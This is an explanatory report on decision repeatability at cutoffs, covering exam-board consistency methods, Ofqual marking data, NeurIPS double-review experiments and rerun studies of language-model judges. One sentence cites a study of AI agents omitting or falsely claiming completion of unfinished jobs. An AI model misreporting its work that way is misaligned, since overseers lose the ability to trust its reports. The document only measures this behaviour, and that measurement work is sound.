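The caseload left after the clerk removed the obvious files has an average score of 50 and a reliability (ρ) of 0.50. Multiplying each score's distance from the average by √ρ moves a file that scored 60 to 57.1. Applying the single-file formula to the corrected scores gives a flip rate of 33 percent, which is right for a bell-shaped caseload. The uncorrected scores give 27 percent. Statisticians often multiply by ρ instead, because that gives the best guess for an individual file (here, 55). But as a group, these guesses are too close together, so they give a flip rate of 39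 percent.

The correction adjusts the spread of the scores but not the shape of their distribution. If half of the files have an expected score of 45 and half have 55, the corrected scores give a flip rate of 32 percent and the uncorrected scores give 25 percent, while the true rate is 27 percent. When the scores have an unusual distribution, a better method is to find a distribution of expected scores that reproduces the observed histogram once noise is added.

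### How exam boards do it

Exam boards take this approach using a method from Livingston and Lewis's *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995). The method needs only the distribution of scores from one sitting, their reliability, the lowest and highest possible scores, and the cutoff.

The method starts by replacing the real exam with an imaginary one made up of equally difficult questions that a candidate gets either right or wrong. It chooses the number of questions that would make the scores as precise as the real ones:

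ñ = [(μ − min)(max − μ) − ρσ²] / [σ²(1 − ρ)]

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the observed scores. Lee's science test had 40 right-or-wrong questions and seven longer ones worth up to 3 points each, and the formula gives it an effective length of 59 questions.

Next, the method estimates how the true scores are distributed. Its model is a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs between a lowest and a highest score, with the shape that best accounts for the observed scores. The binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses, then gives the chance of passing the imaginary exam at each true score. That chance determines how often two sittings would disagree, and the average disagreement rate over all true scores is the estimated flip rate.

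In *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993), Livingston and Lewis found that the estimates were usually within one percentage point of the actual values. Changing the assumed lowest and highest scores affected the effective length but not the estimated consistency.

The binomial step also determines how noise varies along the scale. On the science test, it implies noise of about 4.0 points for a candidate at 50 percent and 2.4 points for one at 90 percent. This is plausible for an exam, where a strong candidate is likely to get few questions wrong. It may not hold for a language model that occasionally misreads a table in a file that is otherwise easy to judge.

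*Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores* (Breyer and Lewis, 1994) instead splits the exam into two comparable halves, each with its own cutoff, and uses the number of candidates who pass both halves, one, or neither to estimate the correlation r between the underlying scores on the two halves. A full exam is twice as long as a half, so its reliability should be 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.70, the full exam has a reliability of 0.82. If scores are also bell-shaped and the cutoff is at the median, the two halves give different results for 25 percent of candidates, and two full exams would give different results for 19 percent. Wan and colleagues found that the estimate depends on how one splits the exam, and they suspected that the method underestimates flips.

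Lee's method, also the source of the spread correction, treats each candidate separately. If someone got 70 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, it assumes a 70 percent chance of answering each one correctly in another version of the exam. It treats the marks on longer questions the same way, then calculates the probability of every possible total and applies the cutoff.

### How well do these methods work?

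Simulations provide the clearest test because the researchers know the true flip rate. The table shows Wan and colleagues' results for their shortest exam when the multiple-choice questions and essays measured only loosely related abilities. The bell-curve method assumes that scores on two versions of the exam jointly follow a bell curve.

| Pass mark | True flip rate | Bell curve | Livingston–Lewis | Lee, uncorrected |
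|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| 65% | 30.4% | 29.3% | 29.4% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 12.8% | 10.7% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

Lee's method missed almost a quarter of the flips without the correction when the pass mark was near the average score. Once corrected, its errors were generally a little smaller than those of the other two methods. On the longest exam, all the methods were within about one point of the true value even without correction, because longer exams have less noise.

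A method can estimate the flip rate accurately and still get the reversal rate wrong. At the 80 percent mark, the Livingston–Lewis estimate of flips was only about one point off. But its estimate of kappa implies that roughly three-quarters of those who passed would fail a second version, while the true figure was about 65 percent. Wan and colleagues could not explain why the method estimated kappa poorly at this mark.

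These simulated scores were close to bell-shaped. Wolkowitz and Smith compared the bell-curve and Livingston–Lewis methods with a simpler method by Wolkowitz that uses a 95 percent interval around each observed score. On a bell-shaped set of scores, the three estimates differed by at most 2 percentage points. On a skewed set, 307 of 1,000 simulated candidates scored exactly 30 out of 31, and with the cutoff at 30, the estimated flip rates were 16, 18 and 26 percent. For a real licensing exam with a cutoff near its most common score, the estimates were 16, 22 and 20 percent, and nobody knows which is closest to the true rate. Language models that give the same few round numbers produce even sharper peaks, so estimates from a smooth curve deserve little trust there.

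A real retest would settle such disagreements, but few studies have one. *Estimating Classification Consistency of Screening Measures* (Gonzalez, Georgeson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 371 students who filled in a depression questionnaire twice in one session, with different page layouts. The questionnaire has 20 questions scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 16 or more is a positive screen. The paper compares the retest with a prediction from a second method of Lee's, published in 2010, which uses only the first set of answers.

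This method uses item response theory, which describes how the probability of each answer depends on a person's underlying level of depression. For each level, it calculates the probability of every answer to every question, then of every total score, and then of a total at or above the cutoff. It uses that last probability to calculate how often two screenings would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, then averages this rate across levels, weighted by how common each level is.

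The method predicted that 13.6 percent of the students would change category, but only 7.0 percent did, with an interval of roughly 4.5 to 10 percent. An unweighted average over the levels gave 9.0 percent, but there is little reason to prefer it because it counts rare levels as heavily as common ones. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that students may have remembered their answers, and that a model with a single underlying trait fitted the data poorly.

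Another likely reason is that the two figures measure different kinds of noise. The students' totals on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.977, while the reliability inferred from how well the 20 questions agreed with each other was 0.88. The cutoff was close to the average score, so the bell-curve formula for a median cutoff should roughly apply. It gives a flip rate of 6.8 percent with a correlation of 0.977, almost exactly the observed rate, and 15.8 percent with 0.88. The correlation between totals is the right measure here because the students answered the same questions both times, whereas agreement among questions indicates how much a total would change with a different set of similar questions.

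The same mistake is easy to make when a language model grades an answer against 20 criteria and adds up the marks. An exam board's method would use the disagreement among the criteria to predict how much the total would change with a different set of 20. It would not predict the effect of running the same grader again, which could be much smaller, or could be larger if the model marks all the criteria in one reply and a single misreading affects many of them.

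### Checking a prediction against reruns

An agency that uses any of these methods should also run a random sample of files twice and count the flips. Suppose it predicts a flip rate of 11.3 percent, and 60 of 400 files flip. The observed rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.5 to 18.5 percent, so the prediction is probably too low.

The predicted and observed totals can agree by accident, so it helps to compare flips at different distances from the cutoff as well. The table of first scores gives the predictions for the fraud model. For example, 200 files that first scored about 65 should produce about six flips between two fresh runs. If twelve occur, the noise may be larger than the agency thought, or the model may make occasional large errors. Too few flips among files that first scored about 50 could mean that the model keeps returning the same round number.

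When the prediction and the count clearly disagree, the count is the better estimate for the cutoff in use, because it relies only on the sample being random. If they agree at every distance, the agency can use the prediction for nearby cutoffs too. For a cutoff far from 50, it should first rerun some files with scores close to the new cutoff, since the noise may be different there.

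## How often do human judgments flip at a cutoff?

The best evidence on human decisions comes from school exams, where researchers have used examiners' errors to predict flips, and from a scientific conference that had two committees judge the same papers.

### Exam grades in England

Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, published *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira) in November 2018. The report analyzed 16.4 million marks from the summer of 2017, covering 453 components (usually single exam papers) in 19 subjects. The marks came from GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and from AS and A levels, taken at about 17 and 18.

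Almost all the marks came from routine quality checks. Senior examiners choose real answers and settle on a "definitive" mark for each. The exam board then mixes these answers into every examiner's workload, where they typically make up about one in twenty answers, and the examiners don't know which ones they are. About 1 percent of the data came from answers that two examiners had marked independently.

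Different examiners often mark different questions on the same script, so the data rarely showed how much a candidate's total would change. Rhead and colleagues calculated this change from the marks on individual questions. For each question, they took the mean and variance of the difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark. They added these up over the whole paper, assuming that errors on different questions were independent, and treated the total error as normally distributed.

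Errors on single questions don't follow a bell curve. In an earlier report with the same title, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) tabulated 2.2 million marks for physics answers, and 95 percent matched the definitive mark exactly. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.27 marks, so the total error over 40 such questions would have a standard deviation of 1.7 marks. The sum of so many small errors is close to a bell curve, but assuming a bell curve is less safe for a history paper with a few long essays.

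The chance that a script gets its definitive grade is the share of the bell curve between that grade's lower and upper boundaries, which is the single-file formula with two cutoffs instead of one. The chance dips at every boundary and is highest at the two ends of the scale, where there is a boundary on only one side. Rhead and colleagues averaged this chance over the marks that real candidates received, so boundaries near common marks affect the average more.

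In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…*, the consultant Dennis Sherwood read figures for one AS history qualification off a chart. The middle grades were about 10 marks wide on a 100-mark scale, and a script in the middle of a B had about a 65 percent chance of keeping that grade, which implies noise of about 5.3 marks. For a script at a grade boundary, the chance was slightly below one half, because half of the errors push it across that boundary and a few of the others carry it past the boundary on the other side of the grade. The average chance across the qualification was about 62 percent.

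Rhead and colleagues had complete data for 86 qualifications in 14 subjects. The average chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of receiving a grade within one step of it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

These rates of agreement with a definitive mark come from a model, not from observed pairs of grades for the same candidates. Converting them to pairwise flip rates depends on how noisy the definitive marks are. If a definitive mark is close to the average that all examiners would give, the disagreement rate is a misclassification rate, and two ordinary examiners would disagree up to 1.4 times as often. If it is as noisy as any other mark, the disagreement rate is already a pairwise flip rate. An agreement rate of 75 percent therefore corresponds to a pairwise flip rate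 of roughly 25 to 35 percent.

The rates may also be too favorable because exam boards tend to choose fairly clear-cut answers for their checks. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had teams of up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 papers. On the 15 papers that appear in both studies, the differences from the principal examiner's total had a standard deviation of 7.1 percent of the maximum mark, compared with 5.2 percent in the quality-check data. That much extra noise would raise a disagreement rate of 25 percent to about 34 percent. Holmes and colleagues think the 7.1 percent figure is probably slightly too high, since the examiners knew that no candidate's result was at stake. Papers that were harder to mark consistently in one study were usually harder in the other too, with a correlation of 0.94.

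### Wider grades and more papers

If candidates are evenly spread over grades w marks wide and the noise has standard deviation σ, the share who miss their definitive grade is about 0.80σ/w under the first-order rule.

Sherwood used grade width to criticize the GCSE grading reform, which replaced letters with numbers. The six grades from 4 to 9 cover the same range as the four old grades from C to A*, so each is about a third narrower. By the formula, about one and a half times as many candidates in that range would miss their definitive grade, but each miss matters less because the steps between grades are smaller. The boundary between grades 3 and 4 is in the same place as the old one between D and C, so the reform did not by itself make decisions at that boundary less repeatable.

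Rhead and colleagues emphasize exam design more. For a given number of grades, grades cover more marks when the exam spreads candidates over more of the mark scale.

Combining papers reduces misgrading because the grade widths add up while the errors partly cancel. Suppose a paper has grades 10 marks wide and noise of 4 marks. Three such papers together have grades 30 marks wide, but noise of only √3 × 4, or 6.9 marks. The share of candidates who don't receive their definitive grade drops from 32 to 18 percent.

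Rhead and colleagues found a gain of this kind in every subject. In mathematics, the average chance of receiving the definitive grade rose from about 88 percent for a single paper to about 96 percent for a whole qualification. In history, it rose only from 51 to about 56 percent. These comparisons are rough because the single-paper averages include papers from qualifications with incomplete data. Combining papers could help less in history because its six qualifications drew on nine papers, while the six in mathematics drew on 18.

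### Is one grade in four wrong?

Sherwood weighted the 14 subjects by their numbers of candidates and got an average agreement rate of about 75 percent. He defined the senior examiner's grade as the right one, and so concluded that one grade in four is wrong. The share of wrong grades ranged from 4 percent in mathematics to 44 percent in history, with economics at 26 percent.

Ofqual objected to the word "wrong". In its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019), it argued that many answers have no single right mark, so more than one grade can legitimately reflect a student's performance. Beth Black, its research director and a co-author of the 2018 study, gives an example in *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). If some examiners give an essay 7 marks and others 8, it is hard to argue that the 8 is an error. Rhead and colleagues call agreement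 with a single definitive mark a relatively stringent test, and expect the rates would be higher if exam boards recorded every legitimate mark.

Ofqual has a good case that the grades should not be called "wrong", but that does not make them more repeatable. Suppose that 35, 36 and 37 are all legitimate marks for a GCSE English script and that grade 4 starts at 36. The student then gets a 3 or a 4 depending on which examiner marks the script, and with a 3 the student has to retake the exam. Sherwood gave this example in *How reliable are exam grades?*, in reply to Mary Curnock Cook, who had called the one-in-four claim a gross misrepresentation.

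Curnock Cook also pointed out that only about 1 percent of AS and A level grades had changed after the previous year's exams (9,910 out of 846,885). This is weak evidence about flips, because Ofqual tells exam boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another, so reviews that follow this rule will leave most flips alone. In 2025, Sherwood noted that nearly 40 percent of marking reviews had found and corrected an error, and asked how many errors remained in unreviewed marks. The 40 percent figure would overstate the error rate in those marks, because schools and students mostly challenge marks that look suspicious. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that they requested reviews for only 2.7 percent of GCSE component entries in summer 2025.

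Newer agreement rates are hard to find. Sherwood has complained that Ofqual published the figures for the 14 subjects only once. When a member of parliament asked about the adequacy of marking, Ofqual (2025) referred her to its existing research and gave no new rates.

### Two committees for the same papers

The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice measured flips directly. In 2014, they sent about 10 percent of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed, or 25.9 percent (the article prints 25.0). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22 of these. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

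Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0 percent), and 50.6 percent of acceptances were of papers that the other committee did not accept. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, these figures would have been 35 and 77 percent.

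In the 23.0 percent figure, 118 papers count as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these papers out and reports 26.6 percent. The reversal rate among accepted papers stays the same, since neither committee had accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

The bell-curve model predicts these results well. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which we use as the reliability, and the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the papers on average. From these numbers, the model predicts a flip rate of 22 percent and a reversal rate among positives of 49 percent. For 2014, with a correlation of 0.55 and 26 percent of papers accepted, it predicts 25 and 48 percent, and the actual figures were 25.9 and 49.4 percent. A reversal rate of about one half is what one should expect from scores this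 noisy and a cutoff this selective, though it surprised many researchers at the time.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened at other cutoffs. They used the senior reviewers' records of which recommended decisions could move up or down and which papers were the best ones, picked for talks. The last column of the table gives the bell-curve prediction for a correlation of 0.586.

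| Papers accepted | Share accepted | Committees disagree | Acceptances reversed | Predicted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual acceptances plus near misses | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 40% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 49% |
| Without the weakest acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 55% |
| Only papers chosen for talks | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 74% |

The model predicts too little disagreement at the strictest cutoff, but few papers were involved. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on three, while the model predicts about seven. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest another reason, that committees choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score.

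When the organizers later asked the senior reviewers about papers the committees had disagreed on, 48 percent of the responses described the paper as borderline. Other flips had little to do with how close the paper was to the cutoff. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. In some cases, only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. These flips resemble the fraud model's occasional large errors.

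In 50 cases, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. Only two of those papers were accepted, so these cases can explain few of the 203 disagreements.

### Noisy judges or different judges?

Different people made the two judgments in the conference experiments and nearly always in the exam data, so the flip rates mix judgment noise with lasting differences between judges. For example, a reviewer who dislikes purely theoretical work might reject the same theory paper every time, but a colleague might accept it.

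Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 reviewers' scores into three parts. The quality that all reviewers saw in a paper contributed 1.28. A reviewer's leniency or severity across all papers contributed only 0.24, and the organizers could correct for it. The remaining 1.27 came from a reviewer's opinion of a particular paper. This part mixes lasting taste with passing noise, and the data cannot separate them because each reviewer scored a paper only once.

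If reviewers' opinions are independent, this split implies more agreement between the committees than was observed. Cortes and Lawrence compare the observed correlation of 0.55 between committees with 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, which is the correlation their model gives for two single reviewers. But each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and averaging three independent opinions should raise the correlation to 0.75. Their simulation, which treats the opinions as independent, predicted that the second committee would accept about 63 percent of the papers the first accepted, but it accepted about half.

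Reviewers on the same committee were probably not independent. They discuss the paper, and their scores tend to converge, so their errors do not cancel as fully as the model assumes. Huang's model, which estimates flips from the public reviews of ICLR, a similar conference, had the same problem. For committees of four, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, compared with 26.6 percent in the NeurIPS experiment. Huang thinks the model counts some of the agreement within a committee as real differences in quality between papers.

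Lasting differences can be large in exams too. On one AS history paper in the study by Holmes and colleagues, the other examiners' marks averaged 11.2 percentage points higher than the principal examiner's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The squares of these numbers are 125 and 104, so more than half of the mean squared difference came from a constant gap in standards. The average gap almost disappeared when marks were compared with the median of all the examiners' marks, which suggests that the principal examiner was the unusual one on this paper. A candidate's agreement with the "definitive" grade would have depended heavily on the principal examiner's severity.

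Exam boards can reduce such effects by giving each question on a script to a different examiner, so that no candidate's total depends on one person's leniency. In a simulation by Holmes and colleagues, this reduced the spread of total marks around the principal examiner's totals by about 10 percent.

Measuring judgment noise alone requires the same person to judge the same case twice without recognizing it, which is difficult with a memorable essay or research paper. If the same people had redone the 2021 reviews with no memory of the first round, probably fewer than 23 percent of decisions would have changed. If 10 percent had changed, lasting differences between the committees alone would have flipped about 21 percent, because the squares of flip rates roughly add.

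## How often do language models change a verdict when the same case is run again?

In published studies, two runs of the same language model on the same case produce different verdicts about 0.1 to 28 percent of the time. Much of this spread comes from the choice of cases, because several researchers deliberately picked close ones.

### Why identical input gives different output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, changes the odds: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "refer" has a probability of 60 percent and "clear" has 40 percent, the software draws "refer" 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 69 percent at 0.5, and 98 percent at 0.1.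 At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the randomness should disappear.

Even with random sampling turned off, commercial services often return different output when the same case is run again, probably because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests they are processing at the same time. Different servers may also have different chips. Some models also pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and other customers' requests can affect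 which ones are used.

The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But one changed token can alter the rest of the reply, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert compare pairs of replies in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The replies differed in the weight given to each argument.

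Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer these causes as hypotheses, as does Ayyagari, since outsiders can't inspect the servers. Tests on researchers' own machines support these hypotheses. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, notes that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found no variation at temperature zero in open models run locally. *JevBench* (2026) covers 22 self-hosted decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model gave identical answers when it received the same request three times.

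### Hard legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 questions from split American appeals and ran each one 20 times on three models from 2024, at a temperature of zero. Each question summarized the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and the model reasoned step by step before naming a winner. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

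The paper shows the split in answers only in charts, so it does not give an exact pairwise flip rate, meaning the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 20 runs of a question split 19 to 1, 10 percent of the pairs disagree, and if they split 10 to 10, 53 percent do. Gemini's pairwise flip rate must therefore lie between 5 and 27 percent.

The first-order rule gives a narrower estimate if we treat the model's leaning toward one party as a score, with the cutoff where it favors neither. The answer changes at least once in 20 runs when the cutoff falls between the lowest and highest scores. With bell-curve noise, those two scores are on average 3.73σ apart, while the scores from two random runs are on average 1.13σ apart. If the density near the cutoff is roughly flat, the chance that two runs disagree is the share of questions that changed divided by about 3.3. This gives about 3 percent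 for Claude, 13 percent for GPT-4o and 15 percent for Gemini.

This conversion works fairly well in Ayyagari's data, where both figures are available. With ten runs, the divisor is 2.7. For the pilot study, the conversion predicts a pairwise rate of 7.3 percent, and the actual rate was 6.4 percent. In the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers from ten models. Among the comparisons whose verdict changed at least once, about 40 percent of the pairs of runs disagreed, and the conversion predicts 37 percent.

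Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran 50 of the questions on o1, which reasons at length before answering and has a fixed temperature of 1. Its answer changed on 28 percent of them, plus or minus 12 points. That rate is probably lower than GPT-4o's, even though o1's temperature setting added more randomness.

### Close comparisons between two answers

Yagubyan's 29 tasks were also deliberately hard. Each paired two good answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. At a temperature of 1, verdicts differed from the majority in an average of 13.6 percent of trials. For each model, this rate was above 20 percent on 28 percent of the tasks, while at least 28 percent of the tasks produced the same verdict in all 50 trials.

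Yagubyan divides the tasks into 14 steadier ones, with a mean departure of 2.9 percent, and 15 others, with a mean of 23.6 percent. These two averages imply a pairwise rate between 14 and 23 percent.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so these were not strictly reruns. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first will change its verdict when the order changes, even with no other noise. In the follow-up at temperature zero, the mean departure fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computers, but the follow-up probably also shuffled the answers, in which case some of the variation could come from their order.

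Yorke ran the same evaluation three times on one day, at temperature zero and with a pinned version of the judge, GPT-4.1. The judge compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. It scored each pair in both orders on a five-step scale from −2 to 2, and the average of the two scores decided whether the outcome was a win, a tie or a loss. On average, 21.2 percent of the outcomes differed between two runs.

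This is a pairwise rate, but it covers three outcomes: win, loss and tie. In 2.0 percent of cases the verdict went from a win for one model to a win for the other, and in another 19.2 percent it moved into or out of a tie. We can compare this with a single-cutoff decision by treating "win or not" and "loss or not" as separate decisions. A move into or out of a tie changes one of them, and a reversal changes both. The two flip rates add up to 19.2 + 2 × 2.0, or 23.2 percent, for an average of 11.6 percent per decision.

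Even 11.6 percent is higher than the 4.9 percent that Ayyagari found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Yorke suggests this is partly because the two models were chosen for being almost equally good, which made many prompts close calls, and partly because each outcome depended on two judgments instead of one.

The format of the reply may matter more. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, only 2.0 to 7.0 percent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7 to 21.2 percent in the setups with reasoning. This fits the idea that a long reply gives small rounding differences more chances to grow. However, some of the shorter setups also left out other instructions, and the result for o1 suggests that longer reasoning doesn't always make a verdict less stable.

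### Comparing like with like

Four other studies test newer models or more ordinary cases. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight models judge whether each of about 6,000 replies on an internet forum would change the original poster's mind. They ran the experiment three times at temperature 0.1. The pairwise rate, which is two-thirds of the share of verdicts that changed across the three runs, was 3.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.8 percent for GPT-5.5, 12 percent for GLM-4.7 and 28 percent for MiniMax-M2.5.

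Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 12 models with three sets of instructions on 534 cases, including some where the model had to decide whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Agreement across five runs at temperature zero was never below 95.5 percent. The best judge matched the human labels closely, which suggests few of the cases were borderline.

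*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted leaving a job unfinished, omitted this from their reports or falsely claimed to have finished. Each of the 774 unfinished jobs received eight verdicts, and all eight agreed for 91.1 percent of them.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 13 decision models three times on 1,273 questions. Four of them never changed an answer between runs, while the least stable, Solar Decide, changed its answer on 7.7 percent of the questions.

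| Study and judge | Cases | Published result | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Claude 3.5 | Split appeals | 10.6% changed in 20 runs | about 3% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, GPT-4o | Split appeals | 43.0% changed in 20 runs | about 13% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Gemini 1.5 | Split appeals | 50.4% changed in 20 runs | about 15% |
| Yagubyan, two OpenAI models | Pairs of good answers, shuffled | 13.6% depart from majority | 14–23% |
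| Yorke, GPT-4.1 | Answers from evenly matched models | 21.2% differ between runs | 21.2%, or 11.6% per cutoff |
| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers from ten models | 4.9% of pairs of runs differ | 4.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Forum replies | 10.2% changed in 3 runs | 6.8% |
| Biskupski and Kleber, 12 models | Mostly safety checks | At least 95.5% agreement | at most 4.5% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reports on unfinished jobs | 8.9% changed in 8 runs | 3–4% |
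| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev | Chemistry answers | 2.9% changed in 5 runs | 1.2–1.7% |

The 50.4 percent at the top of the published results and the 21.2 percent on Arena-Hard probably reflect similar underlying rates for a single cutoff, about 15 and 12 percent. The cases differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking of models, but the rate also depends on the judge. On identical comparisons, Ayyagari found a pairwise rate of 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

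### Do the flips gather near the cutoff?

A test can easily make this prediction true by definition. For example, Yagubyan classifies tasks as easy or hard by their flip rates, so the hard ones were bound to flip more. A fair test needs a measure of closeness that does not come from the runs being compared.

Yorke used the size of the average verdict from one run of the default setup to measure how close a call each prompt was, then counted verdict changes between the other two runs.

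| Margin in a separate run | Outcomes that changed between the other two |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 (strongest preference) | 5.5% |

Flips are more common near the cutoff, but about one in twenty of the verdicts with the largest margins also changed. This is partly a selection effect, because the margin came from a single noisy run and some prompts with a large margin were closer to the cutoff than they looked. But if the noise followed a bell curve, the flip rate should keep falling as the margin grows, and here it levels off. GPT-4.1 may occasionally make large errors, although the difference between 4.3 and 5.5 percent could easily be chance.

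The legal questions fit the prediction less directly. If cases are spread evenly around the cutoff and the noise follows a bell curve, 19–1 splits should be nearly four times as common as 11–9 splits, because a wider range of cases produces an occasional dissent than a near-even split. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had an excess of questions with almost unanimous answers. Claude 3.5 did not, but its answers changed on only 53 questions, so the pattern would be hard to see.

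Each model also has its own borderline cases. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. An agency therefore can't find one model's borderline files by rerunning another model or by asking staff which files look difficult.

### Probabilities and scores against a numeric cutoff

Most of these studies recorded only a verdict or a preference, so we can't tell how far each case was from the cutoff. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* comes closer to the fraud agency's situation. The decision model Jev gave a probability that each of 121 chemistry answers met each of several criteria (819 answer-criterion combinations in all), and counted a criterion as met at 0.5 or above. With this format, 2.9 percent of verdicts changed over five passes. With a second format, in which Jev chose the most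 probable of three labels, 3.3 percent changed. In both formats, every change was on a combination whose average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of 0.5.

That last result is a weaker test than it seems. A yes-or-no verdict can change only if some of the five probabilities are above 0.5 and some below, so the average will be close to 0.5 unless the probabilities vary widely. The result does rule out flips caused by large errors, such as a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 in a single pass.

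Other studies confirm that Jev's noise is small. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran the same 50 comparisons through it twice. The probability moved by 0.014 on average and 0.070 at most, and no decision changed. The medical study found almost the same average change in the probability of the chosen answer.

These figures allow a rough check of the first-order rule. If Jev's probabilities for the chemistry answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density would be 1 per unit of probability, and an average gap of 0.014 would give a flip rate of 1.4 percent. The five passes imply a rate between 1.2 and 1.7 percent. The agreement could be partly luck, because two effects may offset each other. Probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which would lower the density at 0.5 and so reduce flips, but the noise is probably larger in the middle of the scale, which would increase them.

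Ordinary language models can be much noisier. In the same rubric study, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 82 combinations twice, most of them on scales with several levels, and changed its verdict on 11. That is a flip rate of 13 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 22 percent.

Yagubyan also had the two judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, 50 times. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With a cutoff at the median, the bell-curve formula would give flip rates of 31 and 22 percent for these reliabilities. But the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, so the real rates would depend heavily on whether the cutoff was 9 or 10.

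The fraud agency has a general-purpose language model state a probability, compares it with a cutoff and repeats the request. None of these studies did this. Jev is an unreliable stand-in because its probabilities move in small steps, while language models that write out a number mostly use a few round ones, so a single change could be 5 or 10 percentage points.

### Why averages stay steady

A model can change many verdicts and still produce nearly the same total, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a second run flips 1,130 of the fraud agency's 10,000 files. If the flips are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, the number of referrals typically changes by about √1,130, or 34.

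Between Yorke's first two default runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. The net shift of seven is close to the square root of 105, about ten, which is the typical shift when each change is equally likely to favor either model. The overall score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 out of 100.

Small studies also show that totals can stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which the count for Claude Opus 5 on one set of 18 flawed items went from 9 to 8, although seven verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that seven of Jev's 350 decisions changed between two rounds of data collection, but the number of correct decisions changed by only one.

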